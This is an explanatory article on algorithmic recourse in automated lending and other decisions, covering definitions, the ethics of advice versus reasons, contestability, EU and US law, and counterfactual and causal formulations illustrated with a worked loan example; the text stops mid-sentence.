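# Algorithmic recourse, strategic manipulation and preference shift in automated decision systems

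## What is algorithmic recourse?

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision through their own actions. The term also covers advice on how to do this. Machine learning researchers began studying it around 2018, at first mainly for credit scoring. They now study it wherever a trained model helps decide who gets a job interview, a university place, bail or a public service.

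*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) introduces the subject with a 28-year-old software engineer who applies for a mortgage. The bank runs her details through a model and refuses her. She wants to know why, and what she can do to get the loan in future. Unless the bank relaxes its policy, she will have to change something about her situation, and even a good explanation of the refusal may be of little help with that. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives the case of a student who fails a ten-question multiple-choice calculus exam with five right answers. The student would have passed by ticking A on question 3 and B on question 6, which explains the result but is nearly useless for next week's resit. The student would do better to revise derivatives and integrals.

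The bank's program is a decision model, a trained rule that turns a person's recorded features into a score or a yes/no decision. Features are the entries in the record, such as income, debts, age and number of credit cards. The target is what the model tries to predict, here whether the borrower will repay. Since nobody can observe repayment before making the loan, the bank trains the model on past borrowers and treats the score as an estimate. It then accepts everyone whose score reaches a cut-off, called the threshold. The target may be a stand-in for what the institution cares about. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of health costs, which may be a poor measure of health needs.

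An applicant can change a model's decision without changing the underlying fact the model is meant to predict, and much of the later argument about recourse depends on this distinction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) calls a change in the decision "acceptance" and a change in the underlying fact "improvement".

### Three short definitions

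*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed ...", which is the earliest definition in common use. A person may lack this ability, so an auditor can check who in a population has it. Ustun and colleagues did this for models they had trained on the records of 30,000 credit card holders. Under some of the models, part of the population had no route to approval because of a feature marking anyone who had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. A feature marking recent default would have let the same people regain a route to approval after a time. Recourse also depends on the approval threshold, since a person may have a route to approval at one cut-off and none at a stricter one.

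Ustun and colleagues count only changes to "actionable" features. They exclude changes to age, and they allow a person to gain a doctorate but not lose one. Their tool returns a list of sufficient changes, called a flipset, which might include cutting one's current debt from $3,250 to $1,000. Their definition of recourse sets no limit on effort, so a person who must raise her income from $50,000 to $1 million still has recourse. For this reason, they measure difficulty as well as existence. The definition also assumes a fixed model, which ignores the possibility that the bank retrains its model while she is still paying down the debt. The desired outcome is the model's approval, whether or not she can then repay the loan. Ustun and colleagues note that showing a likely defaulter how to obtain a loan could harm her if her ability to repay stays the same.

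*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) instead describes recourse as "an actionable set of changes a person can undertake" to improve their outcome. Recourse here is a list that can be given to the applicant. The paper's contribution is to keep the list realistic by requiring that the changed profile be a likely one among the bank's clients. For a given client, a jump in income might be the smallest change that secures approval, but if people in her circumstances hardly ever manage one, a fixed increase in her monthly payments may be the better suggestion. The list does not give the order in which to make the changes. The paper also uses "outcome" in two senses. In the main formula it means the classifier's decision, while in a second version, for systems that choose treatments, it means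 the result of the treatment.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, define recourse much more broadly, as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies". The process has to work in the actual situation and in many others that could have arisen. They say a person enjoys recourse only if they have a standing power to get decisions reversed if things go wrong, so getting one refusal overturned by luck is not enough.

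Their definition also covers cases that the technical ones miss. The person affected need not be the one who acts. A hospital patient on a morphine drip, for example, may depend on relatives to get an insurer's refusal reversed. The person also need not change anything about herself. If the bank's file wrongly shows a default, the remedy is to correct the file, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call appeal. They distinguish this from "recourse narrowly conceived", where the data are right and the applicant has to change her finances. They do not supply a quantity that an engineer could compute or an auditor could check.

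Whether appeal counts as recourse is a matter of definition. Huang and Grote call appeal contestability and distinguish it from recourse because it aims to change a past decision rather than a future one. If a hiring model screens out an applicant, she can contest the decision by showing that the model misread her CV, or seek recourse by doing another internship and applying again. Computer scientists mostly use "recourse" in this narrow, forward-looking sense, which is more useful for asking how advice changes behaviour.

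Karimi and colleagues compare the three phrases to find what they share. They say a person achieves recourse if she can understand the decision and act on that understanding, which requires answers to both of the mortgage applicant's questions. To show how different the answers are, they reword the questions to ask what profile would have led to the loan, and what actions would have led her to develop that profile. The first answer is a counterfactual explanation, the nearest set of feature values that the model would have accepted. The second is causal recourse, the action that takes the least effort and leads to acceptance, counting its effects on other features.

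More recent work has settled on a definition close to that of Ustun and colleagues, but one that also takes effort into account. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, assume a fixed, deployed system and ask for recommendations that take minimal effort, that the person can carry out, and that lead to approval if she does. They add that what a person can carry out has to be judged individually, since one applicant may easily raise her income by a tenth while another cannot raise it at all, even if a general rule treats income as changeable.

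### Causes, effects and interventions

Research on recourse uses causal models because changing one feature can change others. Budde and colleagues give the simple example of advising someone to raise both her salary and her savings. Savings depend on salary, so a raise alone may increase her savings enough, in which case the advice included an unnecessary step.

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how the variable depends on its causes and on unrecorded factors. The equations run only from cause to effect. If salary contributes to savings, a higher salary means higher savings, but depositing lottery winnings doesn't change one's salary. A graph can show the same relationships, with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

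An action is an intervention in such a model. In the standard version, the person acting sets one variable to a chosen value, which replaces that variable's equation and leaves the other equations unchanged. Only variables downstream of it then change. Setting a feature to a value can therefore have different implications from observing that value. König and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Symptoms are a good predictor because visitors who have them are more often infected. Taking cough drops changes a visitor's symptoms and perhaps the model's prediction, but not whether she is infected, whereas vaccination changes her risk of infection.

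In this example, vaccination is a cause variable, a feature that helps bring about the target. Symptoms are an effect variable because they result from the target and so only indicate it. König and colleagues point out that effect variables can be highly predictive, so the hospital's model may make more mistakes if it relies on them less.

Building a causal model generally takes more than records, because even a large number of them cannot show which of two correlated variables affects the other. Someone has to supply the direction from outside knowledge or an experiment. The model's equations can also be unsuitable when one person's outcome depends on how others do. In Beretta's example, a competition selects the ten best candidates. If every candidate gains five points, each has improved according to the model, but the same ten people win. A bank with a fixed sum to lend would face a similar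 problem.

### A loan with fixed numbers

Suppose that a bank looks at two features. The first, x1, is the applicant's monthly surplus, the money she has left after her bills, in hundreds of euros. The second, x2, is the number of points on her credit record. The bank computes

score = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2

and lends if the score is at least 5. The applicant has a surplus of €400 and four points, so she stands at (4, 4). Her score is 4 and the bank refuses her.

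| | Monthly surplus (x1) | Credit-record points (x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Her present value | 4 | 4 |
| Weight in the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost to her of one more unit | 3 | 1 |
| Knock-on effect of one more unit | raises x2 by 0.5 | none |
| Relation to repayment | cause | effect |

The surplus is a cause variable because she would pay the instalments out of it. The credit record is an effect variable because people who can pay their debts tend to do so, and this appears in the record. But she can also add points by opening credit cards that she never uses. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses dummy card accounts as its standard example of raising a credit score without becoming a better borrower. Extra cards help in the loan example, but real scoring rules differ on this point, and in a made-up flipset from Ustun and colleagues the refused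 person has to go from five cards down to three.

The costs measure effort in arbitrary units. Raising her surplus by a further €100 takes 3 units, since it means longer hours or a cheaper flat, while gaining a record point takes 1. Only the changes she makes directly count, so the half point that follows from a higher surplus adds nothing to the total.

Written as a structural equation, her credit record is

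x2 = 0.5·x1 + u + c

where u stands for everything else in her history that affects the record and c for the points that she adds with unused cards. Nobody observes u, but one can work it out. Before she acts c is 0, so 4 = 2 + u, and u must be 2. With u in hand it is possible to say what would happen to *her*, as opposed to the average applicant, under any action. If she raises her surplus to 6, her record becomes 3 + 2 = 5. If she leaves her surplus alone and adds one point with cards, her record also becomes 5. The effects on the score differ: each unit of surplus adds 0.75 to it, 0.5 directly and 0.25 by way of the record, whereas each point from cards adds 0.5. (The term c departs slightly from the textbook intervention, which would replace the whole equation for x2. Avasarala and colleagues likewise let actions add to what the equations yield.)

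For simplicity, the calculation in the loan example assumes that u stays at 2 until she applies again. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, object that recourse research generally makes this kind of assumption. In practice, recourse involves two decisions about the same person at different times, and an illness or a forgotten bill could change the unrecorded conditions of her life in between.

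The target is whether the applicant is creditworthy, meaning that she will repay. She is creditworthy once x1 reaches 5, regardless of her record. The bank does not know this rule and relies only on the score, but its refusal at (4, 4) happens to be correct because x1 is below 5.

She may improve by working extra hours until her surplus passes €500, which makes her someone who will repay. She may game the score by opening cards, which leaves her exactly as likely to repay as before. Or she may come to want something else, such as a smaller loan, no loan at all, or a life that costs less. Research on recourse has had little to offer on this last possibility because it usually begins once the goal is fixed, whether that is credit, a job or admission, as *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes. These responses can look alike in the bank's data. A credit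 record that goes from 4 to 5 could reflect either €200 more in monthly surplus or a couple of unused cards. An applicant with a higher surplus may be saving hard for the loan, or she may no longer want to spend as much. And if she never applies again, the bank cannot tell whether the advice was too hard to follow or she stopped wanting the house.

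## Why should people who are refused be offered recourse?

The main philosophical argument for recourse starts from how people's plans depend on one another. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe someone who needs a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to look after her family. If the lender refuses her, she can't take the later steps that depended on the loan. They call the capacity to make and carry out such plans temporally extended agency. It requires a society regular enough for people to foresee the results of their actions, and where they can correct errors. Algorithms and bureaucracies now decide who gets many of the things that plans depend on, such as loans, professional certificates and visas. A refused person can plan her next step only if she knows what would lead to a better decision.

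People with little to fall back on need recourse most. In a New Jersey study that Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite, 42% of drivers with suspended licences reported losing their jobs. Of those, 45% could not find another job, and 88% of those who did find one earned less than before.

The need to plan explains why Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse as a standing power. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that some goods consist in reliably providing another good. A friend, unlike someone who happens to be helpful today, would go on favouring you if things went badly. In the same way, someone with recourse can reliably get a decision reversed. She can commit herself to a five-year plan without fearing that a single refusal will end it, so she benefits even if she is never refused.

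This version of the argument values recourse for its consequences. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add another version for readers who follow Kant in basing ethics on human dignity. On that view, dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own goals and direct one's own life. People are less able to do either when they live under rules they can't understand or respond to.

Recourse has to remain useful when the rules change. A student might learn the grade average she needs to enter a computer science course, retake classes for a year to reach it, and find that the university has raised the requirement. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that advice should stay valid until a stated date, even if the rules change for everyone else. Recourse also has to be compatible with a person's other plans. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano mention an academic who fails to find a post. Research universities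 advise her to publish more, while small teaching colleges advise her to stop publishing and build up her teaching, so following one piece of advice means giving up the other.

### When someone else has to act

Most technical definitions of recourse assume that the refused person is the one who acts, which makes them hard to apply to a hospital patient on a morphine drip. This patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, and the bills may bankrupt them if the insurer keeps classing the treatment as "non-routine". Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that someone who foresaw this might reasonably decline the treatment, for fear of being unable to fight a decision from a hospital bed. The lack of recourse would then have damaged the person's plans before the insurer had refused a claim.

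They propose that any system offering recourse should recognise fiduciaries, people with a duty to act for someone else. A fiduciary could be a relative, someone with power of attorney, or someone a court appoints, and could act for children, the elderly, people with disabilities and undocumented immigrants, among others. The system could then measure how much effort an action would take for the fiduciary instead of the person refused.

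Only some remedies can be pursued on another person's behalf. A daughter can correct an error in her father's credit file or argue with his insurer, but she cannot raise his income by working extra hours for him. The hospital case is a dispute about a label, which Venkatasubramanian and Alfano class as an appeal.

Some people who are refused have no reasonable way to change the decision. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight might qualify only after risky surgery, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano doubt that it is humane to recommend this, since a person who declines may feel that she has only herself to blame. They suggest setting a limit on how onerous a recommendation can be. If even the easiest route exceeds the limit, the system would still show it but warn that it is probably too onerous. An auditor could count how often this happens, and a high count would suggest a problem that individuals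 cannot solve themselves.

Critics may object that recourse burdens individuals with problems that call for political solutions, and that the people who need it most have the least time and money to use it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that society can reduce insecurity and offer recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed. For example, a wealthy driver can pay a lawyer to get rid of a parking ticket. This is a good reason to spread recourse more widely, but advice alone will not do so if poorer people lack the time and money to follow it.

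### What the advice assumes

Someone who accepts the argument from agency may still doubt that the usual kind of advice helps people to plan. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines explanations that name a few features and leave out the rest, such as counterfactual explanations and the notices that US lenders send to refused applicants.

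One assumption behind recourse advice is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. A man who is told he needs a higher income to get a loan could ask for a raise, work more hours or change jobs. If the model also uses how long he has been with his employer, a new job may raise his income and still leave him below the threshold. Waiting for a raise improves both features, so he may need a smaller increase than the advice specified. He can't know this if the lender never mentioned length of employment.

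Such explanations also need a common scale for different features. The bank in the loan example could tell the applicant to raise her surplus from 4 to 6, or to raise her credit record from 4 to 6. Either change alone would bring her score to 5. Both are changes of two units, but the first would take 6 units of effort and the second 2. Researchers usually set the scale from the spread of values in the training data, which contain no information about effort. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income on a scale set from one lender's data and $10,000 on a scale set from a competitor's. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice.

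A third assumption is that the loan is the person's only concern. Someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in his current one to improve his credit score. The last assumption is that the model stays the same over time, responds to each feature in a consistent direction and gives only yes-or-no answers. But a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long passes the favoured range. Lenders also set interest rates, and advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may not help someone get a cheap one.

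Lenders could tailor their advice to each applicant if they knew more about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on her privacy to respect her choices. People give lawyers this sort of information, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest, which lenders usually don't have. Barocas and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider imposing such a duty on institutions that explain their decisions.

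Their most lasting objection is that whoever selects the explanation has power over the applicant, because they also select what the applicant will work towards. A lender could choose the interest rate that earns it the most. In the loan example, the bank would prefer the applicant to raise her surplus, because she would then repay, whereas she may prefer to gain the two record points, which is easier. The bank's choice might also be better for her, but the method doesn't ensure this. Causal models and estimates of how difficult each change is for the individual can improve the advice, but the lender still selects it. The lender could let her explore the model herself, but people can reconstruct a model with enough queries, and Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about gaming and trade secrets to refuse.

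### Advice in place of reasons

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that this power can also hide injustice. They imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old woman a loan, mainly because its model counts her age against her. She would have received the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. She can act only on the second, so a system that looks for feasible advice will tell her about her debt and income. She may then spend years paying off debt without learning that her age was the main reason for the refusal, which might have given her grounds for a complaint.

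Complex models can have thousands of such counterfactuals for a single decision. Explanation hacking means searching through them for one that suits the searcher. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare it to p-hacking, in which researchers keep adjusting an analysis until it yields a publishable result. Explanation hacking can happen without bad intentions, for example when developers try to match explanations to what users want to hear. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think that recourse makes it more likely, because developers have to make so many judgements about what is feasible.

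They also argue that advice shifts responsibility onto the person advised. In their example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no furniture and installed fountains along the walls. The tenants could act on this in their next flat, but it would be an absurd explanation of the fire. A bank that offers only advice similarly suggests that the applicant's finances are the problem and that its model is sound.

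One could reply to Sullivan and Kasirzadeh that every true counterfactual teaches the applicant something about the model. They agree, but they distinguish the main factors behind a decision from marginal ones, and say that knowing only a marginal factor gives very little understanding. One could also reply that people want advice they can use. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh don't object to giving such advice, provided that the applicant always receives the main reason too. They would call it a recommendation, following *From Explanation to Recommendation* (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, 2022), which judges recourse by whether it gives people real options. They also answer the argument from agency, saying that knowing why one was refused helps with planning even if one can do nothing about it, because it shows which plans to give up.

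Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest wording that partly addresses this criticism. Their model notice lists the changes that would get a person accepted and includes a contact in case she should already fit the description. This would help an applicant with an error in her file, but the 65-year-old's file is correct, and the notice would not lead her to question the use of her age.

The alternative has difficulties too. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want developers to register their methods in advance and keep to them, but they acknowledge that they have no procedure for picking out the main reasons and that counterfactuals may be unsuitable for this. Huang and Grote object that giving the main reason is sometimes not enough. Suppose an employer's model rejects a candidate, Kenji, mainly for lack of experience, but would have accepted him if he were white and otherwise the same. Huang and Grote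 think he should be able to challenge the decision even though race was not the main reason.

### Recourse and contestation

Kenji and the 65-year-old need to find out whether the decisions about them were acceptable. They can raise that question through contestation, but advice on recourse does not address it, because such advice assumes that the decision was valid.

This matters for some applicants in the loan example. Another applicant has a surplus of €500 and four record points. Her score is 4.5, so the bank refuses her, although she would repay because her surplus has reached €500. The recourse advice would be to gain another record point. She could do that with two minutes' work and an unused credit card, but she would be making up for the bank's mistake.

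Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define contestability formally, as a complement to recourse. They start from the decision maker's own principles. If a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, then refusing someone who would have repaid is normatively incorrect, and she can contest it on that ground. Nobody can foresee repayment with certainty, so the bank also settles on a level of risk, τ. The epistemically correct decision is to lend if

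P(Y = 1 | X = x) > τ

where Y = 1 means that the applicant repays and x stands for her true features. The bank's actual decision can differ from this one because its model only estimates the probability, or because its file contains errors. When it does differ, the decision is epistemically contestable.

Their main claim is that standard explanation methods do not show whether a particular decision was mistaken. Counterfactual explanations can reveal that a model treats two very similar people differently. If the two ought to receive the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the explanation does not identify which. In the loan example, the applicant at (5, 4) and an applicant at (4, 5) receive the same explanation, that one more record point would get them accepted. Refusing the first applicant is an error, since she would repay. Refusing the second is right, and the error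 is that the bank would lend to someone at (4, 6), who would not repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other popular methods. LIME approximates a model around one applicant with a simple linear formula. If the formula implies that asking for a larger loan improves her chances, she may well suspect an error. But the error may affect only applicants similar to her, and most models make errors somewhere. Anchors, which looks for a few feature values that are enough to settle the decision for nearly all similar applicants, has the same limitation. These results assume that the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct, and she learns even less if her intuitions are wrong.

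Freiesleben and colleagues propose other evidence. A bank could train many equally good models and report what share would refuse her. Suppose 70% would refuse her and 30% would accept her. Only one decision is correct, so a model drawn at random from the group has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This gives her an argument for a review, though it does not show that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

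She could also show that the bank has wrong information about her and that the right information would change the result. To do this, she needs to see her data and try other values in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues' proof assumes that the model is otherwise correct, but a model can make wrong decisions even with correct data. If the original applicant's record were really 6 and the bank had entered 4, correcting the file would get her the loan, but she still couldn't repay it with a surplus of €400.

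The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that considering additional evidence does not increase the number of mistakes an ideal predictor makes on average. But a real bank has no model that can process whatever an applicant brings in, so the bank and the applicant would have to negotiate.

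These results are about mistaken predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, where a decision may be accurate and still unacceptable. Counterfactual explanations are more useful in these cases. Huang and Grote argue that "you would have been offered an interview if you were white" can be enough to demand a review. But a single explanation is unlikely to support both a challenge and recourse, because challenges mostly depend on features that people cannot change, while recourse needs features that they can. The number of explanations can also become large, because someone would have to check combinations of features. For example, a model might accept a woman who is not white only if she were both white and a man.

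For this reason, Huang and Grote would let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with the help of a case worker who knows the law and the field. This reduces the institution's power of selection, which Barocas and colleagues and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also wanted to limit. But it costs money, and every extra query reveals a little more about the model and the data behind it.

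### What the law requires

European and US law gives refused people some rights to information, but the rules discussed here do not require lenders to advise them on how to succeed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, deals mostly with contesting decisions. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the decision is based on a contract or consent, she can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

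In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The ruling largely prevents credit agencies from arguing that they only supply a score and leave the decision to the lender.

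The Court of Justice of the European Union then had to settle how much a credit agency must explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little more than that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the operator had refused her as not creditworthy.

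The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. If the agency believes the information includes a trade secret, it has to inform an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side (MLex, 2025, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says*).

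The Court also said that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent different data would have changed the result. This comes close to a counterfactual explanation, and she could use it as advice if it concerned something she can change. But an agency could instead tell her what would have happened at a different age or address. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to the evidence they propose, including the split between equally good models, but the Court did not consider such evidence in this case.

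Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that are only partly automated. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as its date of application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which would also affect when Article 86 has practical effect.

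New consumer credit rules, which apply from 20 November 2026, are more specific about loans. Under Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225, when a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for human intervention. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive excludes mortgages, so it would not help the software engineer who was refused one. It also doesn't require a lender explaining a refusal to say what would lead to an acceptance.

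In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refused applicants an adverse-action notice with specific reasons. Congress hoped these notices would teach people where their credit was deficient. As Barocas and colleagues described the rules in 2019, a notice usually gives no more than four reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The official guidance suggests lenders find the reasons by comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average, either among all applicants or among those who barely passed. This method identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, which may be the hardest to change. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her. A notice may list only "length of residence", without indicating whether she has lived at her address for too short a time or too long.

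## How is recourse defined and computed?

Researchers define good recourse advice as the solution to a minimisation problem, in which a program looks for the smallest or easiest change that would lead to approval. The survey by Karimi and colleagues sets out one such problem for counterfactual explanations and another for causal recourse.

### The nearest accepted profile

A counterfactual explanation is the solution to this problem:

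minimise dist(xCF, xF)

subject to h(xCF) ≠ h(xF), xCF = xF + δ, and xCF in P

Here xF is the applicant's actual ("factual") profile, the list of her recorded feature values, and xCF is an alternative ("counterfactual") profile. The decision model h turns a profile into 0 for refusal or 1 for approval, so the first condition requires the alternative profile to get the opposite decision from hers. δ is the feature-by-feature difference between the two profiles. P is the set of plausible profiles, which resemble the bank's training data. The function dist measures how far apart two profiles are.

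In the loan example, xF is (4, 4), and the bank accepts any profile whose two values sum to at least 10. Which accepted profile is nearest depends on dist. With straight-line distance, it is (5, 5). If dist instead multiplies each change by how hard it is for the applicant, rated 3 for a unit of surplus and 1 for a record point, the nearest is (4, 6), at a distance of 2.

This problem does not describe how one feature affects another. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, deliberately left out causal relations, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and hard to explain to lay people. They also want people to use counterfactuals to check their files for errors. The omission does little harm there, because correcting a wrong debt figure does not alter the other entries, but it matters more when an applicant has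 to change her finances.

### The cheapest action

Causal recourse is the solution to a different problem:

minimise cost(a; xF) over all actions a in A(xF)

subject to h(xCF) ≠ h(xF) and xCF = xSCF(a; xF)

An action a is a set of interventions, each of which changes one feature by a chosen amount. A(xF) is the set of actions open to a person with profile xF, and cost measures the effort an action takes. xSCF(a; xF) is the "structural counterfactual", the profile the person would have after the action and all its knock-on effects.

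A program computes this profile as in the loan example, by working out the unrecorded factors (abduction), applying the change (action) and recalculating everything downstream (prediction). Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a shortcut for models in which the unrecorded factors are simply added to the rest of each equation. For a feature that she does not act on,

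new value = old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes)

where f is the part of the equation that contains the causes. The unrecorded factors cancel out because they are the same before and after.

Suppose the loan applicant raises her surplus by 4/3, from 4 to 5⅓. Her credit record becomes 4 + 0.5 · 5⅓ − 0.5 · 4, or 4⅔. The two values now add up to 10, so her score is 5 and she gets the loan. This takes 4 units of effort. If she instead adds two record points with unused cards, she reaches (4, 6) with 2 units of effort. No mixture of the two takes less effort, because each unit adds 0.5 to her score when spent on cards and only 0.25 when spent on her surplus.

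The advice from both problems is therefore to open the cards. The causal model reduces the cost of the surplus route from 6 to 4, but that is still twice the cost of opening the cards. Improvement-focused recourse adds a condition about repayment, which both problems lack.

The advice can differ for someone else with the same profile. Suppose an applicant at (4, 4) can easily get extra shifts, so adding €100 a month to his surplus takes only 1.2 units of effort. His nearest accepted profile is still (4, 6), at a distance of 2, since (6, 4) is at a distance of 2.4. But the action that takes the least effort is to raise his surplus by 4/3, which takes 1.6 units. The two problems lead to different advice whenever raising surplus by one unit takes between 1 and 1.5 units of effort.

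In a similar example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, an applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest accepted profile has the same salary and a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough for approval. By Karimi et al.'s measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000 directly.

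### From an action to a profile, but not back

A solution to the causal problem always includes an accepted profile, because the program has to calculate the profile that the action produces and check that the model accepts it. This profile need not be the nearest accepted one. In the salary example, the raise produces a profile with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, which is further from the applicant's current profile than the one with $30,000 in the bank.

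The reverse does not work, because δ lists the differences between two profiles but not how to bring them about. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that someone who changes exactly the listed features is guaranteed to reach the counterfactual profile only if those features have no effect on any others. Beretta compares the two problems to a mountaineer's search for a refuge. The nearest refuge in a straight line may be across a ravine, but a mountaineer with a topographic map can find the quickest route, perhaps to a different refuge.

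Following δ can take a person further than necessary. If the bank told the loan applicant to raise her surplus from 4 to 6, she would reach (6, 5) but use 6 units of effort when 4 would have been enough. Following δ can also leave a person below the threshold. Plečko and colleagues describe a lender that requires income to exceed spending by one unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need a raise of 0.5. But if she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, and if she spends all of it, no raise will be enough.

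Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also prove that the easiest causal action never takes more effort than an action taken from a counterfactual explanation. This is almost true by definition, since the second action is one of the candidates in the search for the first. They estimated the difference in effort using a set of German credit records. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938. His counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years, while the causal action was to apply the following year for $800 less. Among 50 refused people, the actions taken from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones for one type of model and 65% more for another. But the researchers obtained the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same records, so these differences are real only if the equations correctly describe what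 would happen when applicants act.

Recorded data are not enough to determine whether a recommended change would get a particular person accepted, even if the direction of every effect is known. Plečko and colleagues construct two causal models that produce identical data. Both have a yes/no feature X and a numerical feature W, and the decision model accepts anyone whose W is at least 1. In the first causal model, switching X on adds 1 to everybody's W. In the second, it adds 1 but also reverses the influence of a person's unrecorded factors, so that those that used to raise W now lower it. If someone whose X is off and whose W is 0.5 switches X on, her W rises to 1.5 under the first model and she is accepted, but under the second it stays at 0.5 and she is rejected.

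Researchers could not distinguish these models with a randomised trial either, because the average effect and the spread of results are the same in both. Distinguishing them would require data on the same people before and after they acted, which lenders seldom collect for this purpose. Karimi and colleagues find in their survey that researchers often address the first problem instead because the second requires so many additional assumptions.

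### Measuring distance and effort

Both problems depend on a measure that someone has to choose. Wachter and colleagues suggest this one for distance:

dist(xCF, xF) = the sum, over all features k, of |xCF,k − xF,k| / MADk

The sum of the absolute changes is called the Manhattan distance. MADk is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between each person's value and the feature's median in the data. Dividing a change by MADk makes it count for less if people vary a lot on that feature. Wachter and colleagues prefer MADk to the standard deviation because a few extreme values hardly affect it. They prefer the Manhattan distance because it tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

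They show how much the choice matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average and their entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the nearest profile with an average predicted grade. These are the results for one white student with a below-average prediction:

| Distance measure | Grade-point average | Exam score |
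|---|---|---|
| None (actual values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared straight-line distance | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| The same, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Manhattan distance, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled measure favours a grade-point average that no student could have, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores and the measure therefore counts changes in them as small. The last measure produces a simple result about the exam. For the two black students in the same table, it gave a higher exam score and a change of race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race but is useless as advice.

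Barocas and colleagues pointed out that scaling by the spread of the data does not measure effort. If the MAD among the bank's clients is 2 for monthly surplus and 1 for record points, the loan applicant's nearest accepted profile is (6, 4), at a distance of 1, while (4, 6) is at a distance of 2. The advice would switch from cards to surplus because other clients' surpluses vary more, even though raising her own surplus is as hard as before.

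Ustun and colleagues measure effort in percentiles, which show where a value stands in the population. They write Qj(v) for the share of people whose value on feature j is at most v, and propose two measures. The maximum percentile shift is
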